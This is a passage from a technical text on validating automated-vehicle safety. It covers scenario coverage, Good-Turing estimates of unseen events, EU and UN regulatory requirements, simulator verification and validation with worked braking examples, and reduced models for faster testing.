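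Coverage can instead be weighted by exposure, by measuring the share of real driving time spent in tested scenario types. This weights common situations properly but gives almost no weight to rare, dangerous ones. Suppose the tested types account for 99.9% of driving time, and in the remaining 0.1% the vehicle causes one death per 10,000 hours. The untested types then contribute 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving, which uses up all of the European Union's indicative figure.

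Some researchers measure coverage inside the software, for example with neuron coverage, the share of a neural network's neurons that at least one test activates. This can show that the tests leave part of the network inactive, but it can miss gaps in the scenarios, because an untested situation might activate only neurons that other tests have already activated.

### Estimating what nobody has recorded

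All these percentages concern situations that somebody has listed. The Good-Turing rule, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates how often situations of unlisted types will occur. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of events:

probability that the next event is of an unseen type ≈ f₁/n.

If a developer has sorted 4,000 recorded events into types, and 12 types occurred exactly once, the estimate is 12/4,000 = 0.3%.

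To see why this works, remove one event from the records and check whether its type occurs among the other 3,999. For 12 of the 4,000 events it does not, so each of those 12 would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest. The same result follows from the probabilities. Let pᵢ be the probability that an event is of type i. The expected number of types seen exactly once in n events is

E[f₁] = n × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

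Suppose each event is of type i with probability pᵢ. After n − 1 events, type i is still unseen with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, so the chance that the next event is of an unseen type is on average Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. This equals E[f₁]/n, where f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once in n events. The rule estimates this chance as f₁/n, using the observed number in place of the expected one.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only 12 such types. Its standard error is approximately √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, where f₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. If f₂ is 8, the standard error is 0.13 percentage points and a 95% interval is about 0.04% to 0.56%.

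The estimate gives the exposure that the previous section lacked for "everything not listed", whose share of the target was 2 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. If the vehicle meets ten events an hour and 0.3% of them are of an unseen type, it meets 0.03 such events per hour, or one every 33 hours. The permitted failure probability in each is then 2 × 10⁻⁸ / 0.03, or about 7 × 10⁻⁷. The developer cannot test for this directly, because the types are unknown, and has to argue from the vehicle's general behaviour, for instance that it slows down whenever it cannot classify what is ahead. More recording would lower the exposure, but slowly, because an estimate of one in a million requires at least a million events with no more than one type seen exactly once.

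The rule assumes that the recorded events are independent draws from the same traffic that the vehicle will meet. Recordings made in summer can't be used to estimate what winter will add. Events from the same place are not independent. If the recording car passes one badly marked roadworks site forty times, an event type that occurs only there is counted forty times instead of once, and the estimate is too low.

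The estimate also depends on how finely the developer divides events into types. If every difference in speed makes a new type, all 4,000 events are unique and the estimate is 100%. If "cut-in" includes everything that enters the lane, from motorcycles to rolling wheels, hardly any type occurs only once and the estimate falls towards zero. A classifier that labels strange events as familiar types also lowers the estimate. The developer should therefore define the types before counting, so that events of one type make similar demands on the vehicle, and have people inspect a sample of the labels. Even a correct estimate covers only new types of event. It does not account for unusual parameter values within known types or show how dangerous the unseen types are.

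### Scenario lists and coverage in the rules

Regulators can prescribe scenarios, prescribe the behaviour to check, or require the manufacturer to justify its own selection. The European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles lists traffic scenarios that manufacturers must consider, including cut-ins. An appendix explains how to derive others by analysing the operating domain and the behaviour it requires, then adding critical scenarios and scenarios with system faults. Manufacturers should not limit scenario parameters to values already found in databases.

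A common list of scenarios sets the same minimum for every vehicle, but a manufacturer can tune its software to a published list, and any list has gaps. *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems*, a French study, looks for combinations of conditions that the EU list doesn't cover well enough. It identifies high speed combined with an obstructed view as especially critical. An example would be a car cutting in after a lorry had hidden it until the last moment.

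China has developed a test method based on traffic law. Its Research Institute of Road Safety divides driving into 12 core tasks and checks compliance against 398 criteria, according to UNECE's *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* (2025). The tests combine simulation, closed sites and public roads, and China was already applying the findings in its pilot of vehicles that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. Unlike the EU list, which specifies situations, the Chinese criteria specify what counts as lawful behaviour in them. Meeting all 398 criteria once therefore does not show that the tests cover the operating domain, because a vehicle can keep a lawful distance when one car cuts in but not when another does.

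*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, an article by Foretellix, which sells scenario-testing software, describes what UN Regulation No. 185 requires when manufacturers select their own test scenarios. The manufacturer must describe how it identifies and generates nominal, critical and failure situations, using data, expert knowledge and random methods. Under paragraph 7.3.2.14, it must also explain how it explores the parameter space and how it selects scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, including those in which the system must start a fallback response such as a controlled stop. The safety case must state the metrics and targets the manufacturer uses to judge whether coverage of the domain and its boundaries is reasonable. Coverage can be measured on the scenarios tested and on the driving abilities the vehicle demonstrates in them.

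A mileage total without an account of the conditions would not meet the regulation's requirement. Foretellix, which has an interest in selling coverage tools, concludes that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation at all. This goes too far, since road tests are one of the three kinds of testing that the regulation combines.

Under paragraph 8.3.2.1.2, assessors check whether virtual, track and road tests together cover enough to support the claims in the safety case. Adding up the attributes covered by each kind of test is not enough. If the simulations include motorcycles at night on dry roads, and the track tests include rain by day, the combined list contains motorcycle, night and rain, but no test has combined all three. The European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), which proposes how to interpret this paragraph, names four items for judging coverage: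 the operating environment, the driving abilities required, the types of scenario and the rules of the road. It asks assessors to consider how the items depend on one another, and notes in a footnote that no single item is sufficient.

The provisions of the regulation that Foretellix describes set no minimum coverage percentage. The guidance is unlikely to add one, since it introduces no new requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A separate European Commission proposal on paragraph 7.3.2.14 encourages manufacturers to justify their choice and number of scenarios, but deletes earlier references to statistical methods for deciding the sample size. Two manufacturers could therefore each report 95% coverage of the same motorway domain using different grids, and an authority would have to compare the grids before comparing the percentages.

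## Validating the detailed simulator against the world

A well-chosen set of cut-ins is useful only if the simulated vehicle behaves in them as the real one would. No developer can show this for every condition. A simulator that predicts braking distance on dry asphalt to within half a metre may be useless on a wet road or for a camera facing a low sun. Validation therefore has to produce a limited claim, such as that simulated gaps are correct to within 1 metre on dry, straight motorways at closing speeds of up to 15 metres per second.

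### Stating the use and checking the computation

The developer first writes down which question the simulator has to answer and how much depends on the answer. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), a voluntary guide from the European Commission's research centre, gives a four-level scale for how much certification relies on the simulation. At the lowest level, engineers use the simulation only to familiarise themselves with the system, and its results don't count towards certification. At the second level, they use it to pick out critical cases. At the third, its results count towards certification for part of the testing domain, and physical tests cover the rest. At the fourth, it replaces the physical certification tests. A simulator with errors of 2 metres may be accurate enough for choosing which cut-ins to run on the test track, but not for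 replacing the track tests.

Verification comes next. Code verification looks for programming errors, and calculation verification estimates the numerical error that remains in a correct program. Suppose that a vehicle closing at 8 metres per second brakes at 4 m/s² until the speeds match. The exact formula gives a distance of 8²/(2 × 4) = 8 metres. A simulator advances in small time steps, and a simple one multiplies the speed at the start of each step by the length of the step:

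| Time step | Computed distance | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 8.4 m | 0.4 m |
| 0.05 s | 8.2 m | 0.2 m |
| 0.025 s | 8.1 m | 0.1 m |

The error halves with the time step, as theory predicts for this method, which is good evidence that the code is right. If the results had settled at 8.3 metres instead, the code would contain a mistake that no smaller step could remove. For equations without a known solution, engineers can pick a solution, work out which extra terms would make the equations produce it, and check that the program returns it. Ciuffo and colleagues note that the software's producer usually does the code verification, although the manufacturer has to obtain the evidence. Whoever builds the simulation has to do the calculation verification, because the numerical error depends on that model and its settings.

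The developer then looks for the parameters that matter most. In the braking example of the earlier sections, the safety margin for an initial gap g, closing speed v, delay τ and deceleration a is

m = g − vτ − v²/(2a) − 2.

For g = 19 metres, v = 8 m/s, τ = 1 second and a = 4 m/s², the margin is +1 metre. An extra 0.1 seconds of delay reduces it by 0.8 metres, an extra 0.1 m/s of closing speed by 0.3 metres, and a loss of 0.1 m/s² of braking by 0.2 metres. How much track time to spend on each parameter also depends on how well the developer already knows it. If the test equipment holds the closing speed to within 0.1 m/s but the delay could be wrong by 0.2 seconds, the delay contributes up to 1.6 metres of error and the closing speed up to 0.3 metres.

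### Calibrating on one dataset and validating on another

Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its results agree with measurements. Suppose that a car on a test track stops from 20 metres per second in 45 metres. Two quite different models reproduce this exactly:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before braking | 1.0 s | 0.5 s |
| Deceleration | 8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Stopping distance from 20 m/s | 45 m | 45 m |
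| Stopping distance from 30 m/s | 86 m | 94 m |
| Gap needed when closing at 8 m/s | 12 m | 9.6 m |

If model A is right, model B overstates the stopping distance at 30 metres per second, which makes it look cautious. But in a cut-in with an 11-metre gap, B predicts that the car stays clear when the real car would hit the one ahead. We can't detect this error from the calibration data, because both models fit them perfectly. A model with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any set of measurements, including the measurement errors.

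Validation data must be able to show that the model is wrong. In this case, a single stop from 30 metres per second would do that. Ciuffo and colleagues recommend that validation scenarios differ from those used for calibration. Randomly splitting one afternoon's repeated stops into a calibration set and a validation set barely achieves this, because both sets share the same tyres, temperature and asphalt. If the model fails validation and the developer refits it to the validation data, those data become calibration data, and the next validation needs new measurements. Measurement precision also limits how accurate anyone can claim the model is. Equipment that samples ten times a second cannot time the start of braking much more precisely than to a tenth of a second, which corresponds to 0.8 metres in this cut-in.

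Ciuffo and colleagues ask the manufacturer to state how far the intended use extends beyond the validation domain, and distinguish between no, partial and full extrapolation. Like scenario coverage, the validation domain depends on combinations of conditions. If braking has been tested at 36 m/s on dry roads and at 15 m/s on wet ones, braking at 36 m/s on a wet road is still outside the domain. At that speed the tyres may begin to float on the water, and a tyre model without this effect would be structurally wrong, however well it fits the slower tests.

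The EU regulation on fully automated vehicles requires enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulator performs the same way in scenarios that weren't tested. No finite set of tests can guarantee this, so the developer can only argue that the same physics applies in the untested scenarios and that the simulator includes it.

### Uncertainty that remains after validation

A validated model still has uncertain inputs and parameters. Monte Carlo simulation can estimate their combined effect by drawing the uncertain values at random many times and recording how much the result varies. For the 19-metre cut-in, suppose the standard deviation is 0.1 seconds for the delay and 0.3 m/s² for the deceleration, which correspond to 0.8 and 0.6 metres of margin. If the two are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1 metre. With a predicted margin of +1 metre and a roughly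 normal distribution, the real margin has a 16% chance of being negative. To reduce this to 5%, the developer should accept only simulated margins of at least 1.6 metres.

The meaning of the 16% depends on the source of the uncertainty. If the delay and the braking vary from run to run, the uncertainty is aleatory. About one in six such cut-ins will fail, and further measurements will not change that. If both are constant but the developer does not know their exact values, the uncertainty is epistemic. Either every such cut-in fails or none does, and better measurements reduce the uncertainty. A developer who treats epistemic uncertainty as aleatory may report a modest failure rate for a vehicle that fails every such cut-in.

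Neither calculation covers errors in the model's structure, such as assuming constant deceleration when real brakes take time to build up pressure. One check is to run a differently built model and see how far the results differ, though both models can share the same wrong assumption.

### Components, trajectories and verdicts

Developers can compare a simulator with the world at the level of components, whole trajectories or verdicts. Component tests measure, for instance, the grip of a tyre on a test rig, the pressure build-up in the brakes, or the distance at which a radar first detects a car. They expose errors that cancel out in tests of the whole vehicle. For example, Model B's delay is too short and its brake is too weak, but a whole-vehicle test at 20 metres per second would miss both errors because they offset each other exactly at that speed. But component tests miss errors in how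 the parts work together, such as a time lag between the sensor model and the brake model. Ciuffo and colleagues consider both kinds of test necessary for the highest credibility.

The usual measure for trajectories is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the simulated and measured values over time. Another is the correlation between the two curves, which is 1 if they rise and fall together in exact proportion. Constant errors don't affect the correlation, so a simulated gap that is always 3 metres too large still has a correlation of 1 with the measured gap.

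Engineers must align the two recordings in time before comparing them. A widespread method, described by Ciuffo and colleagues, starts each recording's clock when the signal first reaches a set level. If that signal is the vehicle's own braking, the alignment hides any error in reaction time, which is the most important error in a cut-in. It is safer to align on an event outside the vehicle under test, such as the merging car's wheel crossing the lane marking.

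Small trajectory errors can reverse a verdict. Suppose that the delay in the 19-metre cut-in is 1.15 seconds in reality and 1 second in the simulator. The gap then falls to 1.8 metres in reality and 3 metres in simulation. The required minimum is 2 metres, so the simulated vehicle passes by 1 metre and the real one fails by 0.2 metres. Yet over the four-second run, the root mean square error of the gap is less than 0.8 metres and the correlation is 0.999. With an initial gap of 25 metres, the same delay error would not change the verdict. A tolerance for trajectory errors is therefore hard to justify without comparing it with the safety margins of the runs it will be applied to.

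Comparing verdicts directly can make a simulator look accurate even when it misses most real failures. Suppose that a developer runs 100 cut-ins both in simulation and on a track. In 95 both vehicles pass, and in one both fail. In three the simulated vehicle passes and the real one fails, and in one the reverse happens. The verdicts agree in 96% of cases, but the simulator predicted only one of the four real failures. A program that printed "pass" every time would also agree in 96% of cases. The comparison is much more informative if most of the runs lie near the boundary between passing and failing. The EU regulation's track test for cut-ins includes both avoidable and unavoidable collisions, so its results could also be used to validate the simulator on both sides of the boundary. Even 60 such pairs without a disagreement would only show, by the 3/n rule, that disagreements occur in less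 than about 5% of comparable cases.

### The area between two distributions

Real stopping distances vary even when the driver or the software does the same thing each time, so a fair comparison is between the distributions of measured and simulated distances. Suppose four measured stops from 20 metres per second take 41, 44, 46 and 49 metres, and four simulated stops with varied tyre and brake values take 44, 45, 45 and 46 metres. Both sets average 45 metres, but the measured distances vary more.

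For each set, let F(x) be the share of stops no longer than x. The area measure is the area between the two curves:

A = ∫ |F_sim(x) − F_real(x)| dx.

| Distance | Measured share | Simulated share | Difference × width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 to 44 m | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 |
| 44 to 45 m | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 |
| 45 to 46 m | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 |
| 46 to 49 m | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 |

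The total is 2 metres. When there are equal numbers of real and simulated stops, the developer can get the same result by sorting both lists, pairing them off and averaging the absolute differences: (3 + 1 + 1 + 3)/4 = 2. The simulated car is right on average but too consistent, and its longest stop is 3 metres shorter than the longest real one. The result is in metres, so the developer can compare it with a safety margin. The developer should also check the direction of the error, because the area is the same whether the simulated stops are too short or too long, and only stops that are too short are dangerous. With few stops, the area will be above zero even for a perfect model, because two small samples from the same distribution rarely match exactly.

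Ciuffo and colleagues describe two common statistical tests for such data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest vertical distance between the curves, here 0.25. If the longest measured stop were 60 metres instead of 49, this distance would still be 0.25, but the area would rise to 4.75 metres. The t-test compares means. It assumes that the model is accurate and rejects that assumption only if the data are sufficiently unlikely under it. An inaccurate simulator is therefore more likely to pass when there are few measurements, which gives developers an incentive to measure little. With these four measured stops, a simulator that always stopped in 40 metres, 5 metres too short, would pass at the usual 5% level.

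A better procedure requires the developer to show that the model is accurate enough. The developer states a tolerance, such as 1 metre, and accepts the model only if a confidence interval for the difference between the means lies entirely within it. With this much scatter, a 90% interval would need about 33 measured stops to fit within that tolerance, even if the two means turned out equal.

### A truck docks in simulation and at model scale

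In *Demonstrating a Scenario-Based Safety Assurance Framework in Practice*, Skoglund, Thorsén and colleagues (2025) tested software that reverses a truck with a semi-trailer from a staging area to a loading dock. They ran the same implementation of the software in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and on a physical 1:14 scale model truck. The only data from a full-size Volvo truck were recorded parking manoeuvres, which helped them define the starting positions.

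In the first comparison, the truck started from the same position in 50 simulated runs and 10 runs of the model truck. The table gives the docking errors in metres, with the model truck's values multiplied by 14:

| Error | Simulated mean | Simulated range | Model truck mean | Model truck range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways | −0.20 | −0.21 to −0.18 | −0.25 | −0.52 to 0.08 |
| Lengthwise | 0.27 | 0.08 to 0.48 | −0.04 | −0.69 to 0.35 |

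Skoglund and colleagues describe the sideways errors as similar once scale is taken into account. The means are similar, but the model truck's errors spread over a range about 20 times as wide as the simulated truck's. Part of this spread comes from the satellite positioning, since an error of 1 centimetre on the model corresponds to 14 centimetres on a full-size truck. The mean lengthwise errors differ by 0.31 metres, so the area between the two distributions is at least that large. The researchers suggest that the simulated truck's greater momentum may lengthen its braking distance.

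In the second comparison, they varied the starting position across 200 simulated and 17 physical runs. In both environments, the trailer strayed furthest from its planned path just after the start and again at the turn. The peak deviation at the turn differed enough between simulation and reality that the researchers called for further adjustment of the simulator.

The study demonstrates a testing process but does not report how many verdicts matched. Its outline of user needs allows docking errors of up to 0.2 metres. The simulated truck's mean lengthwise error exceeds this limit and the model truck's does not, so the verdicts on individual runs could well have differed. The experiment also cannot show which of the two is closer to a real truck, because no full-size truck performed the automated manoeuvre. The difference could come from the simulator, the scale or both.

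The researchers also had trouble placing the model truck exactly at its intended starting position. One remedy is to measure where each physical run started and re-simulate it from there, so that differences in starting position do not count as simulator errors. Wagner's BMW-funded dissertation, *Efficient Scenario-Based Assessment of Automated Driving Systems through Virtual Testing*, builds a test framework on re-simulating real driving tests in this way.

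### Simulated cameras, radar and lidar

The model truck navigated by satellite, so the docking runs did not test perception. Motorway software has to recognise the merging car from sensor data, which are among the hardest things to simulate. A rendered camera image may lack the dirt, blur and glare of a real one. Skoglund and colleagues conclude that simulation is not faithful enough to test a camera in low sunlight, because lens flare depends on the actual lens's shape and coating. Real radar waves also bounce off crash barriers and the road, which can make the radar detect cars that are not there, so a simulator that computes only direct reflections produces data that are too clean. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, picks up reflections from spray and may get hardly any from dark paint.

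To check simulated images, the developer should run the same perception software on matched real and simulated recordings and compare what it detects and when. Whether the images look real to a person is a poor test, because a neural network may react to fine patterns that people do not notice and may ignore flaws that they find obvious.

Matching the detection rate, one of the metrics that the EU regulation suggests, is not enough to validate the simulator. Suppose that a camera takes ten images a second, and that the software misses the merging car in 10% of them, both on the road and in simulation. If the simulated misses are independent, the chance that any given five images in a row are all misses is 1 in 100,000. If spray on the road blinds the real camera for half a second at a time, five misses in a row are common. At a closing speed of 8 metres per second, a half-second delay brings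 the vehicle 4 metres closer to the merging car before it brakes. The simulated vehicle almost never brakes that late, even though the detection rates are the same.

Developers can also bring real sensors or real data into the test. Ciuffo and colleagues describe several ways of doing so:

- Playback feeds recorded sensor data to the software. The data are real, but they do not change when the vehicle brakes earlier than it did in the recording.
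- Over-the-air stimulation sends artificial signals to the real sensor, so the test includes both the sensor and the perception software.
- Raw data injection bypasses the sensor but still tests the perception software.
- Object list injection tells the vehicle directly where the other cars are. It bypasses perception altogether, so a pass in such a test is no evidence that the vehicle would have seen the merging car.

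Some newer simulators learn to generate sensor data from recorded drives, which raises validation problems of its own.

### Matching the evidence to the risk

No developer can validate every part of a simulator to the same depth. NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, bases the effort on two ratings, influence and consequence, which Ciuffo and colleagues adapt for vehicles. Influence is how much the decision rests on the simulation. It is negligible if there are ample test data for the real system in its real environment, and "controlling" if there are no data for the real system or a similar one and no other model. Consequence ranges from negligible to catastrophic, which includes death. The two ratings together determine whether a full credibility assessment is required, left to the authority's discretion, or of low priority.

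For the automated vehicle, a wrong verdict about a motorway cut-in could kill someone, so the consequence is always catastrophic and cases differ only in how much the simulation influences the verdict. A simulation of braking on a dry road has little influence because hundreds of track tests also support the verdict. If nobody has physically tested a motorcycle cutting in at night in heavy rain, the simulation of that case has a great deal of influence.

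The standard also grades individual aspects of a simulation from 0 to 4. Level 4 validation requires all outputs to agree with the real system over its full range of operation in its real environment. Level 3 requires all key outputs to agree with the real system in a representative environment, and level 2 requires most key outputs to agree with a sufficiently similar system. A 1:14 model truck is at most a similar system, so the docking comparison could not go beyond level 2. The grades should stay separate, because an average would let excellent record-keeping make up for missing validation.

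ASME V&V 40, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' 2018 standard for computer models of medical devices, follows the same principle. The analyst states the decision and the model's role in it, then rates the model risk, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision. A glucose model used to plan a closely supervised trial of an insulin pump has less influence than one that replaces the trial. The analyst also sets a goal for each part of the evidence, such as the number of test samples or the similarity between the tests and the intended use. Higher risk calls for stricter goals, but the standard sets no general accuracy threshold.

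This is a sensible way to distribute effort, but no rating scheme can make up for missing measurements. A simulation has the most influence where real tests are too rare or too dangerous, and the measurements needed to validate it are missing there too. Sometimes the developer can test the components separately, for example wet tyres on a rig and the camera behind artificial spray. If that is impossible, the remaining options are to add a larger safety margin or to remove the condition from the operational design domain.

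### The European rules and ISO/PAS 34506

The European Commission sets out five properties of a credible simulation in Annex III, Part 4 of its 2022 regulation. The examples in the last column apply them to the cut-in:

| Property | Meaning | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the simulation can do, and the associated risks | A list of modelled and omitted effects, such as spray |
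| Accuracy | How well it reproduces the target data | Measured and simulated stopping distances |
| Correctness | How sound and robust its data and algorithms are | The time-step test |
| Usability | What training and experience it requires | Training records of those who run it |
| Fitness for purpose | How suitable it is for the operating domain and the assessment | A comparison of the validation domain with the planned scenarios |

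Manufacturers must store every version of the simulator that produced data for certification, and be able to trace each result to its version and settings. If a model contains random elements, they must be able to repeat a run exactly. They must also document numerical errors, identify the most critical parameters, and show that the validation data cover the functions being simulated.

Under the later paragraphs, on validation and uncertainty, the manufacturer chooses the metrics, the validation scenarios and the required level of agreement, and must justify that level for the purpose of the test. It then estimates the uncertainty in the model's inputs, parameters and structure, carries it through to the results, and adds safety margins to match. The manufacturer records all this in a "simulation handbook". The approval authority must assess the documents and can choose to carry out its own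 physical tests. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment mainly about automated parking, left Part 4 unchanged.

The regulation gives no numerical threshold for agreement. Ciuffo and colleagues argue that simulators differ too much for any common threshold to be meaningful. Their argument is reasonable, but without a threshold a manufacturer can choose a tolerance that fits its results, as it could with a safety criterion. An authority can guard against this by asking for the tolerance, and the safety margins the manufacturer derived it from, before validation begins.

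A common method for such assessments appeared only in November 2026. ISO/PAS 34506:2026 is the first international standard for qualifying virtual test environments for automated vehicles, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. Siddartha Khastgir of Warwick and Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada led the work. The standard provides qualification at three levels:

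- Performance of the simulation environment. For the cut-in, this would concern matters such as the agreement between simulated and measured stops.
- Process of development, for example how the developer tests and documents each change to the simulator.
- Usage, for example whether the people running the cut-ins stay within the validation domain.

Under this scheme, accurate results from one version of the simulator would not be enough if the developer made uncontrolled changes to it, or if a test team validated it only on dry roads and then used it for wet ones. The standard can support the evidence for approval under UN Regulation No. 185 but does not replace the regulation's requirements, Highways News reports. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, which develops automated driving software and contributed to the standard, welcomed it and said he looked forward to seeing it extended to the latest simulation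 methods.

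## Building a reduced model that keeps what safety depends on

A validated detailed simulator can still be too slow to run as many times as estimating a failure rate requires. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) needed about 28 seconds of computing for each cut-in they tested in the CARLA simulator. At that rate, a million cut-ins would take one computer nearly eleven months. A reduced model is faster because it leaves things out, and the developer has to choose what to leave out so that the verdicts stay the same.

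### Braking distance with and without build-up

The margin formula in the previous section, with closing speed v, delay τ and constant deceleration a, treats both cars as points on a line. During the delay the gap shrinks by vτ. The closing speed then takes v/a seconds to fall to zero and averages v/2, so the gap shrinks by another v²/(2a). To avoid contact, the vehicle needs an initial gap of

d = vτ + v²/(2a).

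For v = 10 m/s, τ = 0.5 seconds and a = 6 m/s², this is 5 + 8.3 = 13.3 metres.

Real brakes take time to reach full force. Suppose that the deceleration rises linearly from zero to a over b seconds. By the end of the build-up, the closing speed has fallen to v − ab/2 and the gap has shrunk by vb − ab²/6. Constant braking then uses up a further (v − ab/2)²/(2a). Adding everything together gives

d = vτ + v²/(2a) + vb/2 − ab²/24.

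With b = 0.4 seconds, the last two terms add 1.96 metres, so the vehicle needs 15.3 metres. Gaps between 13.3 and 15.3 metres are all missed failures, because the simpler model predicts a pass but the vehicle crashes. At 14 metres, for example, the model predicts 0.7 metres to spare, but with build-up the vehicle hits the car ahead at 3.9 m/s.

The extra distance is almost exactly vb/2, so the developer can correct the simple formula without adding computing time by adding half the build-up time to the delay. With τ = 0.7 seconds, the formula gives 15.33 metres, which overestimates the distance by a safe 4 centimetres.

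Both formulas also assume that the merging car keeps its speed. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies the same kind of constant-deceleration model to objects that the software misses or falsely detects, and warns that the model can underestimate the risk when other road users accelerate or brake. If the merging car brakes gently at 2 m/s² throughout, the gap needed in the simple model rises from 13.3 to 20.4 metres.

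### Four ways to reduce a model

| Method | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified physics | The effects that an engineer considers important | All other effects, such as wheel slip |
| Projection | The patterns that vary most in a set of detailed runs | Small patterns, and any that did not occur in those runs |
| Statistical surrogate | The link between scenario parameters and result | Everything that happens during the run |
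| Formal abstraction | Every behaviour of the original | Which of the permitted behaviours really occur |

The braking formulas are simplified physics, and steering is often simplified too, with the kinematic bicycle model, which treats the two wheels on each axle as one and ignores slipping and skidding. *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (2018) compares it with a much more detailed vehicle model on curves and finds it valid up to a sideways acceleration of 0.5μg, where μ is the friction coefficient of the road and g is gravity. If the automated vehicle avoids the merging car by moving 3.5 metres sideways in 2.5 seconds, its sideways acceleration peaks at about 3.5 m/s². On a dry road with μ = 0.9, the limit is 4.4 m/s² and the model is adequate. On a wet road with μ = 0.5, the limit is 2.5 m/s², and the simulated car may complete a swerve in which the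 real one would skid. Such limits are rough. For a bicycle model with a simple tyre, *Model Validity in Observers* (2025) cites one work that sets the limit at 0.2g and another at 0.4g.

Projection starts from a detailed model with a large number N of variables, such as the temperatures at 10,000 points of a brake disc. (They matter because very hot brakes lose force.) Let x be the list of these variables, u the inputs, such as brake pressure, and dx/dt = f(x, u) the equations. The engineer runs the detailed model, stores x at many moments, and applies a singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that sorts the patterns in the stored data by how much of the variation they explain. The first r patterns, perhaps five, become the columns of a matrix V. The reduced model assumes that x is always a mixture of these patterns, in amounts z:

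x ≈ Vz, dz/dt = Vᵀ f(Vz, u).

The computer now solves for r unknowns instead of 10,000. *Adaptive Basis Construction and Improved Error Estimation for Parametric Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2019) gives a more general form with a second matrix in place of Vᵀ. If f is nonlinear, the computer may still have to evaluate all N components of f at every step, in which case the reduced model saves little computation without a further approximation.

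A pattern that explains little of the variation can still matter for safety. If the singular values are 100, 10 and 1, their squares are 10,000, 100 and 1, so the first two patterns explain 99.99% of the variation. The third could still be a hot spot that weakens the brakes. Some methods therefore tailor the reduction to a chosen output, as in *Accelerated estimation of quantities of interest via adjoint-based model reduction* (2026). For certification, the obvious output is the safety margin. If the stored runs contain only single stops, no choice of patterns can make up for the missing data on a disc that has been hot since the top of a long descent.

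A statistical surrogate skips the equations and predicts the result directly from the scenario parameters. One example is a Gaussian process, which also estimates its own uncertainty. Let m be the margins from a set of detailed runs, K a table of the assumed covariances between those runs, and k the covariances between each run and a new scenario. Then

predicted margin = kᵀK⁻¹m, variance = s² − kᵀK⁻¹k.

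A common choice for the covariance of two scenarios at distance D is s² exp(−D²/(2ℓ²)), where s is the typical size of a margin and ℓ is the distance over which results stay similar. In the cut-in with build-up, initial gaps of 16 and 24 metres give margins of −1.3 and +6.7 metres against the 2-metre criterion. From these two results, with s and ℓ both set to 5 metres, the Gaussian process predicts a margin of +3.1 metres for a gap of 20 metres, with a standard deviation of 2.1 metres. The detailed run would give +2.7 metres.

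The prediction is almost instant, but it relies on the margin varying smoothly. If the driving software brakes at gaps below 19 metres and changes lane at larger ones, the margin may jump at 19 metres, and a surrogate with no runs near the jump will predict a gradual change instead. One precaution is to lower every prediction by an estimate of the surrogate's largest error. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning* (2022) does this for a neural-network surrogate. The resulting lower bound on the margin holds at a stated confidence for all but a small, stated share of scenarios.

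A formal abstraction permits everything the original model can do and possibly more. *OVERT* (2021) expresses this as R_O ⊆ R_A, where R_O is the set of states the original can reach and R_A is the set the abstraction can reach. So if R_A contains no collision, the original model cannot reach one either.

For the cut-in, the abstraction could allow any deceleration between zero and 6 m/s² during the 0.4-second build-up, followed by 6 m/s². The worst permitted behaviour is no braking until the build-up ends, which requires a gap of 10 × 0.9 + 8.3 = 17.3 metres. Above 17.3 metres, the vehicle is safe however the brake force builds up. However, the abstraction reports spurious failures for gaps between 15.3 and 17.3 metres. Adding 0.2 seconds to the delay instead is more accurate for a linear build-up, but too optimistic for a brake whose force builds up slowly at first.

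When the original is a set of equations, software can sometimes prove that an abstraction contains all its behaviors. *Neural Abstractions* (2023) trains a neural network to imitate the equations, then uses a solver to look for states where the error exceeds the permitted bound. It adds any such states to the training data and repeats the process until the solver proves that none remain. A real car has no complete equations, so engineers can only compare the abstraction with measurements. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) requires the model's reachable outputs to contain all those of the real system. The paper notes that a finite number of samples can check this condition but cannot prove it in general, so in practice the guarantee for a real vehicle is statistical.

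### Replacing sensors with their errors

Perception and control software often take up most of the run time in a vehicle simulation, according to *GAS* (2022). With a perception-error model, the simulator doesn't have to render camera images or simulate radar echoes. The model takes the exact positions of surrounding objects from the simulator, deletes or shifts some of them as the real perception software would, and passes the altered list to the planning software, which still runs.

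In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) built such a model from 1,000 recorded scenes of 20 seconds each. They ran the perception part of Apollo, an open-source driving system, on the recordings and compared its output with human-checked positions. They divided the surroundings into zones by 30-degree sectors and 10-metre rings, and fitted seven numbers for each zone at each of four levels of visibility. Two describe how objects appear and disappear, and five describe the error in position. Where data were scarce, they used information from neighbouring zones.

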